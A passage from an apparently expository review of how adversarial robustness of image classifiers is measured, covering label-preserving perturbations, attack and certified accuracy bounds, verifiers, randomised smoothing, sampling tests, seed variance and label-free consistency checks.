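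Both findings can be correct, because the distances are between collected images, while the uncertainty concerns the labels those images might have received. An image of another class could also lie in the gap between collected images. The handmade digits were not part of MNIST, and Tramèr and colleagues stress that people can label many images that would never appear in the dataset.

For ordinary photographs perturbed at 2/255 or 8/255, it still seems reasonable to assume that the original label holds, since the changes are barely visible and there is no recorded counterexample. The main exceptions are images that were already ambiguous. For MNIST at 0.3 or 0.4, human judgements show that the assumption often fails.

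### Allowing only perturbations that keep the label

Another approach is to restrict the neighbourhood to perturbations that preserve the true label. The corrupted-instance and error-region definitions then agree, because c(x') = c(x) for every perturbation that remains. In *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026) calculated the effect of this restriction exactly for linear classifiers.

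In the simplest version, an input x has the true label +1 or −1 according to the sign of w*·x, a weighted sum of its coordinates. The classifier uses the sign of w·x, with weights w learned from data. A perturbation δ is "consistent" if it leaves the true score unchanged, so w*·δ = 0 and δ is perpendicular to w*. Only the part of w that is perpendicular to w*, written w⊥, can help an attacker who must obey this restriction. In the L2 norm, an attack that changes the prediction exists if

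ε‖w‖ ≥ |w·x| without the restriction,

ε‖w⊥‖ ≥ |w·x| with it.

The restriction is therefore equivalent to multiplying the radius by ρ = ‖w⊥‖/‖w‖, the sine of the angle between w and w*. If the cosine of the angle is 0.9, then ρ is about 0.44, so consistent attacks of size ε are as effective as unrestricted attacks of size 0.44ε. If the classifier has learned the right direction exactly, ρ is zero and no consistent attack exists. Its ordinary robust error is still positive, because unrestricted perturbations can push inputs across the true boundary.

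Vilucchio and colleagues define three errors. The ordinary robust error allows all perturbations within ε. The consistent robust error allows only consistent ones, and the consistent boundary error also leaves out inputs that the classifier got wrong before the attack. For every classifier,

consistent boundary error ≤ consistent robust error ≤ robust error.

Keeping the true score constant is stricter than keeping the true label constant, since an input can move towards the true boundary without crossing it. The error from all label-preserving perturbations therefore lies between the consistent robust error and the ordinary robust error. The consistent and ordinary errors both fell as training data grew, but the consistent error fell faster. This is expected because more data bring w closer to the direction of w*, and in the limit only the ordinary error still penalises the classifier for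 following the true boundary.

For photographs there is no known w*. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, try to infer from training images which changes would alter the true label. They call a perturbation safe if it preserves that label and unsafe if it does not. They point out that robust accuracy measures "stability rather than correctness". In one of their examples, Gaussian noise, motion blur and a change in colour saturation, each with an L-infinity size of 240/255, leave a photograph of a rose hip recognisable, but another perturbation of the same size turns it into an image of a different class.

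They replace the norm with projected displacement. The direction from x to a training image x̃ of another class counts as unsafe. For a perturbation δ, the method calculates how far δ moves x in that direction and divides this by half the distance from x to x̃. It repeats this for 50 images from each of the other classes and takes the largest value. With a limit of 1, an attacker can't move x more than halfway towards any of these images. Noise can be much larger because it doesn't point towards a particular image.

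Muthukumar and colleagues tested projected displacement on ImageNet with 30 types of corruption at five levels of severity, applying each to 5,000 images. For comparison, they treated the difference between two images with different labels as an unsafe perturbation. No L-infinity radius could exclude the unsafe perturbations without also excluding many of the corruptions. Projected displacement and DreamSim, a similarity measure trained on human judgements, could both exclude the unsafe perturbations while admitting most of the corruptions.

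This is encouraging, but the experiment assumes that the corruptions preserve the label. Muthukumar and colleagues themselves say that severe weather and digital corruptions tend to remove most of the signal from an image. Replacing one photograph with another is also much easier to recognise than the 20-pixel edit that turned a 3 into a 5.

### How evaluators can find the new label

*Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* uses the corrupted-instance definition instead of the error-region one because c(x') is usually unknown. Diochnos and colleagues had earlier separated the definition of a quantity from the method of estimating it. They held that comparisons with c(x) or h(x) can approximate the quantity when c(x') is unknown, but should not replace its definition.

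In synthetic tasks such as the conjunctions, the spheres and the linear classifiers, a rule generates the labels, so c(x') is known for every input. These tasks allow exact comparisons between definitions, but they can't show how often the true label changes in real data.

Human labellers can supply c(x') for real images, but labels are expensive, so Tramèr and colleagues made one set of perturbed digits and used it for every network instead of attacking each network separately. The errors they found are real, but a search aimed at one network could find more, so such a study gives only a lower bound on error-region risk. Labellers may also disagree or see no digit at all. Tramèr and colleagues label such images "garbage" and do not count them as invariance-based examples, though counting them would change the score.

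Some transformations have a known effect on the label. A photograph of a cat shifted by three pixels still shows a cat, so perturbed accuracy and error-region accuracy are the same for this change. Turning a handwritten 6 upside down produces a 9, so an evaluator can check whether the prediction changes to 9. Evaluators can't do this for arbitrary changes to thousands of pixels within a ball, because they don't know in advance how those changes affect the label.

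Even without knowing the true label c(x') of every perturbed input, an evaluator can bound the difference between robust accuracy and its error-region counterpart, the share of inputs with no error anywhere in their neighbourhood. The two can disagree only at inputs whose neighbourhood contains a change of true label, so they differ by at most the share of such inputs. If that share is 2% and robust accuracy is 60%, the error-region figure is between 58% and 62%. The share is hard to establish because a search can miss label changes. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, people relabelled 26% of the handmade images, so the two figures could differ by 26 percentage points or more.

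## Estimating the measures over a whole neighbourhood: attacks, certificates and sampling

A worst-case measure depends on every point in a neighbourhood, and evaluators can rarely check them all. The neighbourhood of one CIFAR-10 image at 8/255 can contain up to about 10³⁷⁸⁰ images. A computer that had classified a billion billion images per second since the Big Bang would have checked fewer than 10³⁶. Enumeration works for very small sets of perturbations, such as a grid of 775 rotations and shifts, but not for a ball in 3,072 dimensions.

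Evaluators can instead attack the classifier, try to prove that it gets no neighbour wrong, or draw neighbours at random to estimate how many fail. These methods measure different things, so their results need different names.

### Bounds from above and below

If an attack finds a neighbour of x that the classifier mislabels, x fails the worst-case test. A failed attack doesn't prove that x passes, because a better attack might succeed. Accuracy under attack, the share of inputs that the classifier gets right and that no attack breaks, is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy. Certified accuracy, which counts only inputs with a certificate for the correct label, is a lower bound, because a classifier can be robust at an input even if no one has proved it.

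Suppose a classifier labels 820 of 1,000 test images correctly. An attack makes it mislabel 250 of those 820, and a verifier certifies 480 of them as robust.

| Outcome | Images | Robust? |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassified before any perturbation | 180 | No |
| Correct at first, broken by the attack | 250 | No |
| Certified with the correct label | 480 | Yes |
| Neither broken nor certified | 90 | Unknown |

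Accuracy under attack is 570/1,000, or 57%, and certified accuracy is 48%. Robust accuracy, which equals worst-case combined label stability, lies between them. The true attack success rate, which a perfect attack would achieve, is between 250/820 = 30.5% and 340/820 = 41.5%. A stronger attack could lower the 57% and a better verifier could raise the 48% without any change to the classifier.

The two figures bound the same quantity only if they come from the same classifier, test images, norm and radius. Even then, they may not show which of two classifiers is more robust. If a second classifier has bounds of 52% and 60%, either one could be more robust. Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, write that ranking classifiers by accuracy under attack may give a different order from ranking them by robust accuracy, because accuracy under attack depends on the attack used. They are especially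 concerned about adversarial training, which trains a network on the output of an attack that may resemble the one used to test it.

### Standardised attacks and the RobustBench scores

Many attacks follow the gradient of the loss, which indicates how a small change to each pixel would affect the network's error. Projected gradient descent (PGD), for example, takes a small step that increases the loss, moves the image back into the neighbourhood if it has left it, and repeats. PGD can get stuck before it finds an adversarial example, and some networks have gradients that don't lead it to one even though adversarial examples exist nearby.

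AutoAttack reduces this risk by combining four attacks that need no tuning for each network. They include white-box attacks, which use the network's internals, and black-box attacks, which use only its outputs. An image survives if all four fail. RobustBench uses AutoAttack for its leaderboard, but Croce and colleagues also invite outside evaluations with adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence, especially where AutoAttack shows signs of overestimating robustness.

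An early version of the RobustBench leaderboard, from about the end of 2020, shows how another attack can lower the score. According to *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, AutoAttack gave the leading CIFAR-10 network a robust accuracy of 65.88%, while the network's developers had reported 65.87%. The leaderboard used the lower figure, a difference of only one of the 10,000 test images. This is the right rule because the lowest valid upper bound is the most informative.

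Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, analysed 186 adversarially trained networks from RobustBench. The highest score for CIFAR-10 in the L-infinity norm at ε = 8/255 was 75.28%, about nine points above the best score in 2020, although the analysis included no CIFAR-10 networks newer than 2024. The network with this score had 93.6% accuracy on unperturbed images (clean accuracy), 5.9 points below the 99.5% of the best ordinary classifier that Bunzel used for comparison.

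RobustBench counts images that were misclassified before the attack as failures, so the difference between clean accuracy and accuracy under attack is the share of all images that were classified correctly before the attack but misclassified under it. The last column of the table gives this difference, calculated from Bunzel's averages. CIFAR-100 is an image collection like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes.

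| Dataset, norm and ε | Networks | Mean clean accuracy | Mean accuracy under attack | Broken by attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 34.05 points |
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 15.43 points |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 34.49 points |
| ImageNet, L-infinity, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 26.43 points |

Accuracy under attack is 21 points lower on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10 at the same radius, but the attack breaks almost the same share of images on both. About half of the failures on CIFAR-100 (33.4 of 67.9 points) are images that the networks got wrong before any attack.

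### How a verifier proves that nothing changes

Kwiatkowska and Zhang call a verifier sound if every property it reports as proved holds. A complete verifier also never returns "unknown", and every violation it reports is real. Incomplete verifiers return "unknown" for some inputs but can handle larger networks. Certified accuracy requires a sound verifier but not a complete one, because an "unknown" only makes the lower bound looser.

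Most incomplete verifiers use bound propagation. They start with the range of each input value and calculate, layer by layer, how large or small each value in the network can become. If the lowest possible score of the correct class is above the highest possible score of every other class, the property holds.

A toy network shows why this can fail. Let its only input x range from −1 to 1, and let it compute u = max(0, x) and v = max(0, −x). The correct class leads the other by a margin of 1.5 − u − v. Since u + v is the absolute value of x, the margin is always at least 0.5, and the network is robust. But a verifier that tracks only the range of each value finds that u and v can each be anything from 0 to 1, so the margin might be as low as −0.5. This bound is too low because the calculation allows u = 1 and v = 1 together, which would require x to be both 1 and −1.

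Linear bounds keep some of the lost information. On this range u is at most (1 + x)/2 and v is at most (1 − x)/2. These bounds add up to 1, so the margin is at least 0.5, which proves the property. In larger networks such bounds may again be too loose. The verifier can then split the problem into cases, a strategy called branch and bound. Here it could treat negative and positive x separately. In each case either u or v is zero, so even the simple ranges give a margin of at least 0.5. With enough splits, branch and bound can settle many properties that one pass leaves open, but the number of cases can grow exponentially.

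The program α,β-CROWN combines linear bounds with branch and bound. It won the annual verification competition, VNN-COMP, every year from 2021 to 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Each problem in the competition consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets nothing for answering "unknown" or running out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer.

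These scores compare verifiers and don't measure how robust the networks are, because the benchmarks leave out some images. For the benchmark on vision transformers, a type of image network, the proposers used CIFAR-10 images at an L-infinity radius of 1/255. They removed images for which PGD found an adversarial example, using 100 steps and 1,000 restarts, and images that a simple verifier could certify. The remaining images correspond to the 90 undecided images in the earlier example, so proving 60% of these problems doesn't mean the network's certified accuracy is 60%. The CIFAR-100 benchmark also leaves out the easy proofs, but it keeps some images with known adversarial examples, about 18% of the problems, to catch verifiers that claim false proofs.

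Network size is still an obstacle. One competition network has 138 million parameters, but the properties tested on it range from changes to a single pixel to changes in all 150,528 input values. The vision transformers have only two or three layers and clean accuracies of about 60%.

Rounding is a further difficulty, because many proofs assume exact arithmetic but computers have limited precision. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026) cites a benchmark that targets rounding errors, on which 3% of the verifiers' verdicts were wrong. In VNN-COMP 2026, a counterexample had to lie exactly within the allowed neighbourhood. A counterexample for which the network's output met the conditions for a violation only to within 0.0001 still earned the tool its points, but it did not overturn another tool's proof. Certified accuracy is therefore a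 strict lower bound only if the proof also covers the arithmetic of the deployed program.

Certified scores are usually quoted at smaller radii than attack scores. For example, Zhang and Sun cite 62.84% as the best certified CIFAR-10 result of 2023, at an L-infinity radius of 2/255. Le and Cao list later gains of 2.7 percentage points for a 2025 paper and 8 points for a 2026 paper. Each gain is relative to that paper's own baseline, so adding them to 62.84% would not give the current record. The 62.84% certified score and the 75.28% attack score are also not lower and upper bounds on the same robustness, because they come from different networks and the attack score is for a radius four times as large.

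### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing obtains a certificate from random samples. Instead of certifying the original classifier h, it builds a new one, g, which adds Gaussian noise to x many times and returns the class that h predicts most often. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed the method in its best-known form in 2019. If h predicts the leading class with probability p > 1/2 under noise with standard deviation σ, then g gives the same label to every input within a Euclidean distance of

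R = σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations of a normal distribution.

The formula comes from the least favourable case, in which h predicts "cat" on one side of a flat boundary and "dog" on the other. If x is on the cat side at distance R from the boundary, h labels a noisy copy of x "cat" with probability p = Φ(R/σ). Moving x straight to the boundary lowers this probability to 1/2, and "cat" loses its majority. For any other shape of the "cat" region with the same p, moving x by a distance R leaves the probability at 1/2 or higher.

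With σ = 0.25, a probability p of 90% certifies a radius of 0.32. The usual L2 radius of 0.5 requires a probability of 97.7%. The evaluator can only estimate p, so they use a lower confidence limit in its place, and the certificate holds only with the chosen confidence. Even if 1,000 noisy copies all receive the label "cat", the lower limit at 95% confidence is 99.7%, which gives a radius of 0.69. A larger radius would need more samples or stronger noise, and stronger noise makes the images harder to classify.

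Mu and Lim point out that the method suits the L2 norm best. Covering the whole L-infinity ball of radius 8/255 around a CIFAR-10 image would require a certificate with an L2 radius of 1.74, the distance from the image to the ball's corners. With σ = 0.25, that would take over a trillion noisy copies of each image.

The certificate shows that g's prediction is consistent, not that it is correct. The usual score, certified accuracy, also compares the prediction with y. It counts an input as a failure if the prediction is wrong or if the samples give no clear majority. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on the robust accuracy of g. The bound doesn't apply to h, whose prediction may change after a tiny perturbation even where g's is stable.

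### What to do with inputs that were wrong from the start

On a correctly classified input, h(x) = y, so any change of label is also an error, and an attack on accuracy is the same search as an attack on consistency. On a misclassified input, the prediction is already wrong without any perturbation, so only consistency requires a search. The classifier might keep the same wrong label throughout the neighbourhood, in which case it is still consistent there.

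To estimate prediction consistency, the attack must try to move the prediction away from h(x), not from the true label y. Suppose a network labels a cat photograph "dog". An attack given the true label "cat" pushes the image further away from "cat", which may leave the "dog" prediction unchanged or even strengthen it. The evaluator would then overestimate consistency. Giving the attack "dog" as the correct label avoids this problem, and the same substitution works for a verifier.

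In the example with 1,000 images, suppose that an attack changes the label of 100 of the 180 misclassified images and a verifier proves that 50 others keep theirs. Worst-case consistency is then at least (480 + 50)/1,000 = 53% and at most (570 + 80)/1,000 = 65%. If nobody tests those 180 images, the range is 48% to 75%.

Published evaluations treat misclassified inputs differently. Le and Cao verify that the prediction stays the same as h(x), so a misclassified input can pass if its prediction is stable. The satellite study in *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* excludes misclassified inputs and reports a fraction of the correctly classified ones, which is a certified counterpart of one minus the attack success rate. In a VNN-COMP robustness problem, the verifier checks whether any class other than a specified one can score highest. A misclassified image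 fails immediately if the specified class is y, but is tested for prediction consistency if it is h(x).

| Evaluation | Misclassified inputs |
|---|---|
| RobustBench | Counted as failures |
| Certified accuracy from randomised smoothing | Counted as failures |
| Satellite study | Skipped |
| Le and Cao | Tested for consistency |
| VNN-COMP | Depends on the class in the specification |

The choice of denominator can change the result substantially. Dividing the 480 certified images in the example by the 820 correct ones, as in the satellite study, gives a score of 58.5% instead of 48%. This certified score should be a lower bound, but it is now higher than the 57% under attack, which should be an upper bound. The contradiction disappears when both scores use the same denominator.

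### What a thousand random neighbours can show

Random sampling estimates what share of a neighbourhood fails. Suppose an evaluator draws 1,000 random neighbours of an image and the classifier labels all of them correctly. If the true failing share were q, this would happen with probability (1 − q)^1000, which is 5% when q is 0.30%. The evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.3% of neighbours fail. If one of the 1,000 had failed, the upper limit would be about 0.47%.

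The limit doesn't depend on the number of pixels or the kind of network, and the evaluator needs only the predictions. But 0.3% of a neighbourhood with 17^3072 images is still a 3,778-digit number of images, and a single failure among them makes the worst-case score zero. About three million draws would lower the limit to one in a million, but they still wouldn't rule out a failure.

The 95% confidence level also applies to each image separately, so if 1,000 images each had a failing share of exactly 0.3%, about 50 would pass the test by chance.

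For samples with some failures, Mu and Lim recommend the exact binomial test. Let k be the number of failures among n random neighbours, and κ the largest failing share that the evaluator will accept. The p-value is the probability of seeing at most k failures if the true share were κ:

p-value = Σ (n choose i) κ^i (1 − κ)^(n−i), summed from i = 0 to k.

The image passes if the p-value is at most a chosen significance level α, such as 0.05. With 30 draws, two failures and κ = 1%, the p-value is 0.9967, so the image doesn't pass.

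Mu and Lim compare the exact test with the Agresti–Coull interval, an approximation used in earlier work, and conclude that the approximation would wrongly pass the same image. But they read the interval backwards. Its lower limit for the failing share is 1.53%, and a share above 1% is evidence against robustness. The upper limit, about 19%, decides whether the image passes, so both methods fail it. With no failures in 1,000 draws, the approximation gives an upper limit of 0.33%, slightly more cautious than the exact test's 0.30%. The exact test is still the safer default because it doesn't rely on an approximation for small samples.

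Some proofs also rest on sampling. In the satellite study, the sensor readings are processed before they reach the network, and the verifier can't analyse this step. The researchers therefore perturbed each series of readings ten times, processed the results and recorded the lowest and highest value in each position. The verifier then proved that the network's label was constant within these limits. For random noise, the probability that an eleventh perturbation would fall outside the limits in any given position is up to 2/11, or 18%. It would probably not be far outside, since using 100 perturbations instead of ten widened the limits by only about 2%. The proof holds for all inputs within the recorded limits, but not for every perturbation that the researchers wanted to cover.

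### Six definitions and a proposed replacement

Mu and Lim argue that researchers have never agreed on which quantity represents robustness. They compare six definitions, which state when an input passes:

| Definition | Condition for an input to pass | Can it be computed? |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness | h(x) = y, and no neighbour is misclassified | Intractable |
| Attack failure rate | A given attack finds no misclassified neighbour | Yes |
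| Adversarial accuracy | h(x) = y, and a given attack finds no misclassified neighbour | Yes |
| Deterministic certified robust accuracy | A proof shows that the input meets the first definition | For some inputs |
| Probabilistic robustness | At most a share κ of random neighbours are misclassified | Not with certainty from samples |
| Probabilistic robust accuracy | A statistical test at level α supports a failing share of at most κ | Yes |

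Attack failure rate differs from adversarial accuracy only in not requiring h(x) = y, so a misclassified image can pass it. Probabilistic robustness doesn't require h(x) = y either, but the evaluator has to choose κ, the largest failing share allowed. An image with a failing share of 5% passes at κ = 10% and fails at κ = 1%. The version with a statistical test adds another setting, α. Mu and Lim object that scores with different settings are hard to compare and that generous settings inflate them.

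Their alternative, tower robustness, has neither parameter. It is the probability that the classifier gives the label y to a random neighbour x' of a random input x:

P(h(x') = y), with ‖x' − x‖ ≤ ε.

The name comes from the tower law, a rule of probability that lets one average within each neighbourhood first and then over all neighbourhoods. This is the average form of perturbed accuracy, with neighbours drawn uniformly from the ball. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on it, because an input with a certificate contributes 1 to both.

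Mu and Lim don't report this average directly. They first test each image for a failing share of at most κ, and then convert the share of images that pass, P, into bounds on tower robustness:

lower bound = (1 − κ)(P − α)/(1 + α)

upper bound = 1 − κ + κP/(1 − α).

At their default of κ = α = 0.1, these bounds are very loose. If every image passes, the lower bound is 0.9 × 0.9/1.1 = 73.6%. If no image passes, the upper bound is 90%. The denominator 1 + α comes from a sign error in the derivation and should be 1 − α. Correcting it would strengthen the lower bound, raising its maximum to 90% at the default settings.

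Mu and Lim tested six training methods on MNIST at ε = 0.1 and CIFAR-10 at 8/255, both in the L-infinity norm, using all 10,000 test images of each. On CIFAR-10, the highest lower bound was over 90.6%, for a network trained with CVaR, a method from *Probabilistically Robust Learning* that limits the share of harmful perturbations. PGD adversarial training came second, at slightly above 80%. Both figures exceed 73.6%, the maximum the formula allows at the default settings, so the figures must come from the smaller values of κ and α that Mu and Lim also tried.

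Tower robustness is far more lenient than robust accuracy. A different PGD-trained network on the 2020 RobustBench leaderboard had 44.04% accuracy under attack at the same radius. The two measures can also rank networks differently. A network trained to be easy to certify had one of the lowest bounds on tower robustness, even though certificates are the stricter evidence.

The definition is clear and useful for random perturbations, but using κ and α seems unnecessary. An evaluator could draw one random neighbour for each of the 10,000 test images and count the correct predictions. If the test images are independent draws from the data distribution, the fraction correct is within 1.4 percentage points of the true value with 95% confidence, by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error. These 10,000 predictions give a much narrower range than 73.6% to 100%.

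### The same network with another random seed

All these figures describe one trained network. A number called the seed determines the random choices made in training, such as the starting values of the parameters. Le and Cao trained ten networks that differed only in their seeds and verified each on the same 100 handwritten digits from MNIST, using α,β-CROWN with a limit of five minutes per image. Training stopped once accuracy reached 99.4%, so the networks were almost equally accurate.

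| L-infinity ε | Mean share certified | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |

The standard deviation of accuracy was only 0.057 points. Le and Cao also recorded the largest improvement in each of eleven papers on certified robustness. These ranged from about 2 to 10 points, and none of the papers gave a confidence interval. A gain of that size from one training run per method could be due to chance if the methods vary as much as these networks did.

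It is uncertain whether they do. Le and Cao used ordinary training, while many papers on certified robustness use training designed to make proofs easier. They also chose radii at which the average falls steeply, so a small difference between networks has a large effect. An image counts as certified only if the verifier finishes in time, so part of the variation may come from how hard each network is to analyse. Attacking the uncertified images would have shown how much of the variation reflects real adversarial examples.

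In a second experiment, the networks classified photographs of the surface of Mars by whether they showed frost. The standard deviation was between 4.9 and 6.3 points at five of the six radii and 11.8 at the sixth. Le and Cao compare the published gains with the 11.8-point figure, which makes their case look stronger than the other radii would. Accuracy matters more here because training stopped at 84% accuracy. At the smallest radius, ε = 0.0003, the verifier certified 77.3% of images on average, but this figure includes consistent predictions whether or not they are correct. If about 16 of the 100 images were misclassified, certified accuracy could be as low as 61%.

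Le and Cao also tested whether seeds that score well on one set of images score well on another. They split the 100 images into halves and correlated the networks' scores on the two. The correlation was at least 0.97 for MNIST but fell to 0.31 for the Mars photographs. They conclude that an advantage on one test set may not carry over to another. But the small sample may explain much of the weaker correlation. With 100 images and a pass rate of about 60%, chance alone can produce a standard deviation of up to about 5 points, close to the one they observed at most radii. The seeds may therefore have differed too little for 50 images to show which were better.

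One could respond to the variation by training several networks and deploying the one with the most certificates. Le and Cao object that this tunes the seed on the test data. The chosen network's certificates would still be valid for the images the verifier checked, since a proof doesn't depend on how the network was chosen. But the certified share would tend to be higher on those images than on new ones, so the evaluator should measure it again on images not used to choose the network.

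## What can be measured without labels

Once a classifier is in use, its inputs usually arrive without labels. A company that runs an image classifier on customers' photographs has each photograph x and the prediction h(x). It can also make a perturbed version x' and obtain h(x'), but it doesn't know the true label y. Prediction consistency requires only h(x) and h(x'), so the company can compute it. Clean accuracy, perturbed accuracy, combined label stability and the attack success rate all require y, and the error-region measure requires the true label of x'.

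Any method that estimates accuracy from unlabelled inputs relies on an assumption about how predictions and true labels are related. Suppose that two sets of true labels are possible for the same photographs, and that the classifier's predictions match 90% of one set and 40% of the other. A formula that uses only the photographs and predictions gives the same estimate in both cases, so at least one estimate is wrong.

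### Checking relations instead of answers

Software testers call the lack of known correct answers the oracle problem. Zhang and colleagues consider machine learning an especially difficult case because people build these systems to answer questions that have no known answer yet. A common response is metamorphic testing, which checks a relation between several outputs. For example, a tester who doesn't know the sine of 1.3 can still check that a program returns the same value for 1.3 and π − 1.3. If the values differ, at least one is wrong.

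The condition h(x') = h(x) is the simplest such relation for a classifier. Others require the prediction to change in a particular way. For example, when a handwritten 6 is turned upside down, the prediction should change from 6 to 9.

If x and x' have the same true label but receive different predictions, at least one prediction is wrong. Writing C for consistency, it follows that

clean error rate + perturbed error rate ≥ 1 − C.

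With C = 79%, the two error rates add up to at least 21%, so the average of clean and perturbed accuracy is at most 89.5%. The earlier five-cell example had this consistency, but its error rates were 18% and 26%, which add up to 44%. The check misses more than half of these errors, mainly because nine of the 100 images kept the same wrong label.

More perturbations can expose more errors. If a network labels seven versions of a photograph "cat" four times and "dog" three times, at least three of the predictions are wrong. But consistency alone cannot give a lower bound on accuracy, because all seven predictions could agree and be wrong, as often happens with a classifier that gives every input the same label.

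### What a labelled test set adds

Suppose the company also knows the clean accuracy A from a labelled test set. A share 1 − A of inputs is misclassified before perturbation, and a share 1 − C changes its prediction. Even if these groups don't overlap, a share A + C − 1 belongs to neither. The classifier gets these inputs right and keeps its answer, so they count towards combined label stability, which also can't exceed A or C. Therefore

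A + C − 1 ≤ combined label stability ≤ min(A, C).

With A = 82% and C = 79%, the range is 61% to 79%. The lower end occurs if all the predictions that change were correct at first. The upper end occurs if all the wrong predictions (18% of the total) change, along with correct predictions that make up another 3%. The width of the range is the smaller of 1 − A and 1 − C, as long as A + C is at least 100%. A consistency of 98% would narrow the range to between 80% and 82%.

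An evaluator who can run the classifier on perturbed copies of the labelled images can measure combined label stability directly and doesn't need this bound. The bound helps when only the accuracy figure is available, perhaps because the test images are confidential medical scans. It is still subject to sampling error. If A comes from 1,000 labelled images and C from 10,000 others, A + C has a 95% margin of error of about 2.5 points, so a cautious lower limit would be 58.5% instead of 61%.

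The bound also requires A and C to describe the same distribution of inputs. Suppose customers' photographs are darker than the test photographs, and the classifier is right on only 60% of the customers' photographs, with a consistency of 79%. Using the accuracy measured on the test photographs, the company would calculate a range of 61% to 79%, but the correct range is 39% to 60%. A sudden fall in consistency may be a sign of such a change in the inputs, called distribution shift, but the shift can also lower accuracy while consistency stays the same.

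### Are stable predictions more likely to be correct?

In the five-cell example, the classifier was right before the perturbation on 70 of the 79 images whose prediction stayed the same (89%), but on only 12 of the 21 whose prediction changed (57%). Stability could therefore help the company decide which predictions to trust. But a neural network already provides a confidence score, which takes less computation. A function called softmax converts the network's class scores into probabilities, and the highest probability is its confidence.

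Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, compared the two signals. Their Decision Consistency Framework applies six mild changes, or operators, to each image:

- rotation by 2 degrees
- a 10% increase in brightness
- a 10% increase in contrast
- weak Gaussian noise
- slight blur
- JPEG compression at quality 75.

The share of operators that leave the prediction unchanged is the image's "label stability", which here means plain consistency. "Confidence deviation" is the average change in the highest probability. The consistency score combines them:

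consistency score = ½ × label stability + ½ × (1 − confidence deviation).

If five of the six operators preserve the label and confidence changes by 0.10 on average, the score is ½ × 0.833 + ½ × 0.90 = 0.867.

Kalita and Singh ran 201 evaluations on three collections of ordinary photographs and one of retinal scans. They used the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) to measure how well each score separated correct from incorrect predictions. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counted as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

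| Networks | Evaluations | Confidence | Consistency score | Label stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, only the last layer trained for the task | 48 | 0.876 | 0.819 | 0.700 |
| Transformers, only the last layer trained for the task | 36 | 0.891 | 0.855 | 0.707 |
| Fully trained on CIFAR-10 | 42 | 0.920 | 0.904 | 0.781 |
| Thirteen mixed architectures | 39 | 0.865 | 0.778 | 0.704 |
| Networks with five last layers | 36 | 0.851 | 0.786 | 0.678 |

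Every value is above 0.5, so stable predictions were more likely to be correct, but confidence predicted correctness better in all five groups. For the first group, whose earlier layers were frozen, the difference was 0.057, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.043 to 0.073. The consistency score also requires seven passes through the network instead of one, and computing it took 8 to 15 times as long.

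Label stability does poorly partly because it is coarse. With six operators it has only seven possible values, so if its average is 97%, at least 82% of images must share the highest value. When Kalita and Singh looked only at predictions with a confidence of at least 0.90, label stability scored 0.508, no better than chance, while the margin between the two highest class scores reached 0.773.

### How the margin limits a change of label

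Let γ be the margin before perturbation, and let Δ be the list of changes that the perturbation causes in the class scores. Kalita and Singh prove that if the label changes, then

γ ≤ √2 ‖Δ‖₂.

For another class to match the top class's score, the fall in the top class's score and the rise in the other's must add up to at least γ. The smallest Euclidean change that achieves this moves each score by γ/2 and has length γ/√2. For example, if the two highest scores are 5 and 3, the label can't change unless ‖Δ‖₂ is at least 1.41.

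A change of label therefore depends on the margin, which the evaluator already knows, and on how far the scores move. Stability can add information only if the scores move differently for correct and incorrect predictions that looked the same before perturbation. Kalita and Singh tested this in 84 evaluations, sorting the images in each into ten groups by margin. Within the groups, how far the scores moved separated correct from incorrect predictions with an AUROC of only 0.515. On ordinary images, stability seems to be mostly a noisier version of the margin.

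### A no-flip certificate from unlabelled images

The same inequality can certify stability without labels. For each of n unlabelled calibration images, Kalita and Singh apply the six operators and record R, which is √2 times the largest ‖Δ‖₂. They choose an allowed failure rate β and sort the values of R from smallest to largest. The threshold q is the value in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − β)⌉, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With n = 1,000 and β = 5%, this is the 951st value. A new image receives a certificate if its margin is above q. Checking the margin takes one pass through the network.

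If a certified image did change its label under one of the operators, its own R would have to be at least γ, and therefore above q. But if the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its R is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,001 values. The probability that it exceeds the 951st calibration value is at most 50/1,001, just under 5%. Hence

P(the image is certified and its label changes) ≤ β.

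This method is a form of conformal prediction, which uses ranks to obtain guarantees without assuming a particular distribution. The guarantee covers only the six operators, whereas the worst-case certificates cover a whole neighbourhood. It limits the share of all images that are both certified and unstable, not the share of certified images that are unstable. At β = 5%, the method certified 23.2% of images on average, so the guarantee would allow more than a fifth of the certified images to change label, but only roughly one in a thousand did.

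The guarantee held in all 84 evaluations, but in some of them it was almost certain to hold. For the convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, the method certified only 1.2% of images, so the average failure rate would have been far below 5% even if every certified image had changed label.

The classifier was correct on 98.9% of certified images and 82.6% of the rest. Kalita and Singh suggest using the certificate to filter for reliable predictions. But the filter selects images with large margins, so the difference in accuracy mostly confirms that the margin is a good guide to correctness. The certificate guarantees only stability. When Kalita and Singh calibrated it on clean CIFAR-10 images and applied it to corrupted ones, it certified less than 1% of them, and none changed label.

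### Noise and attacks

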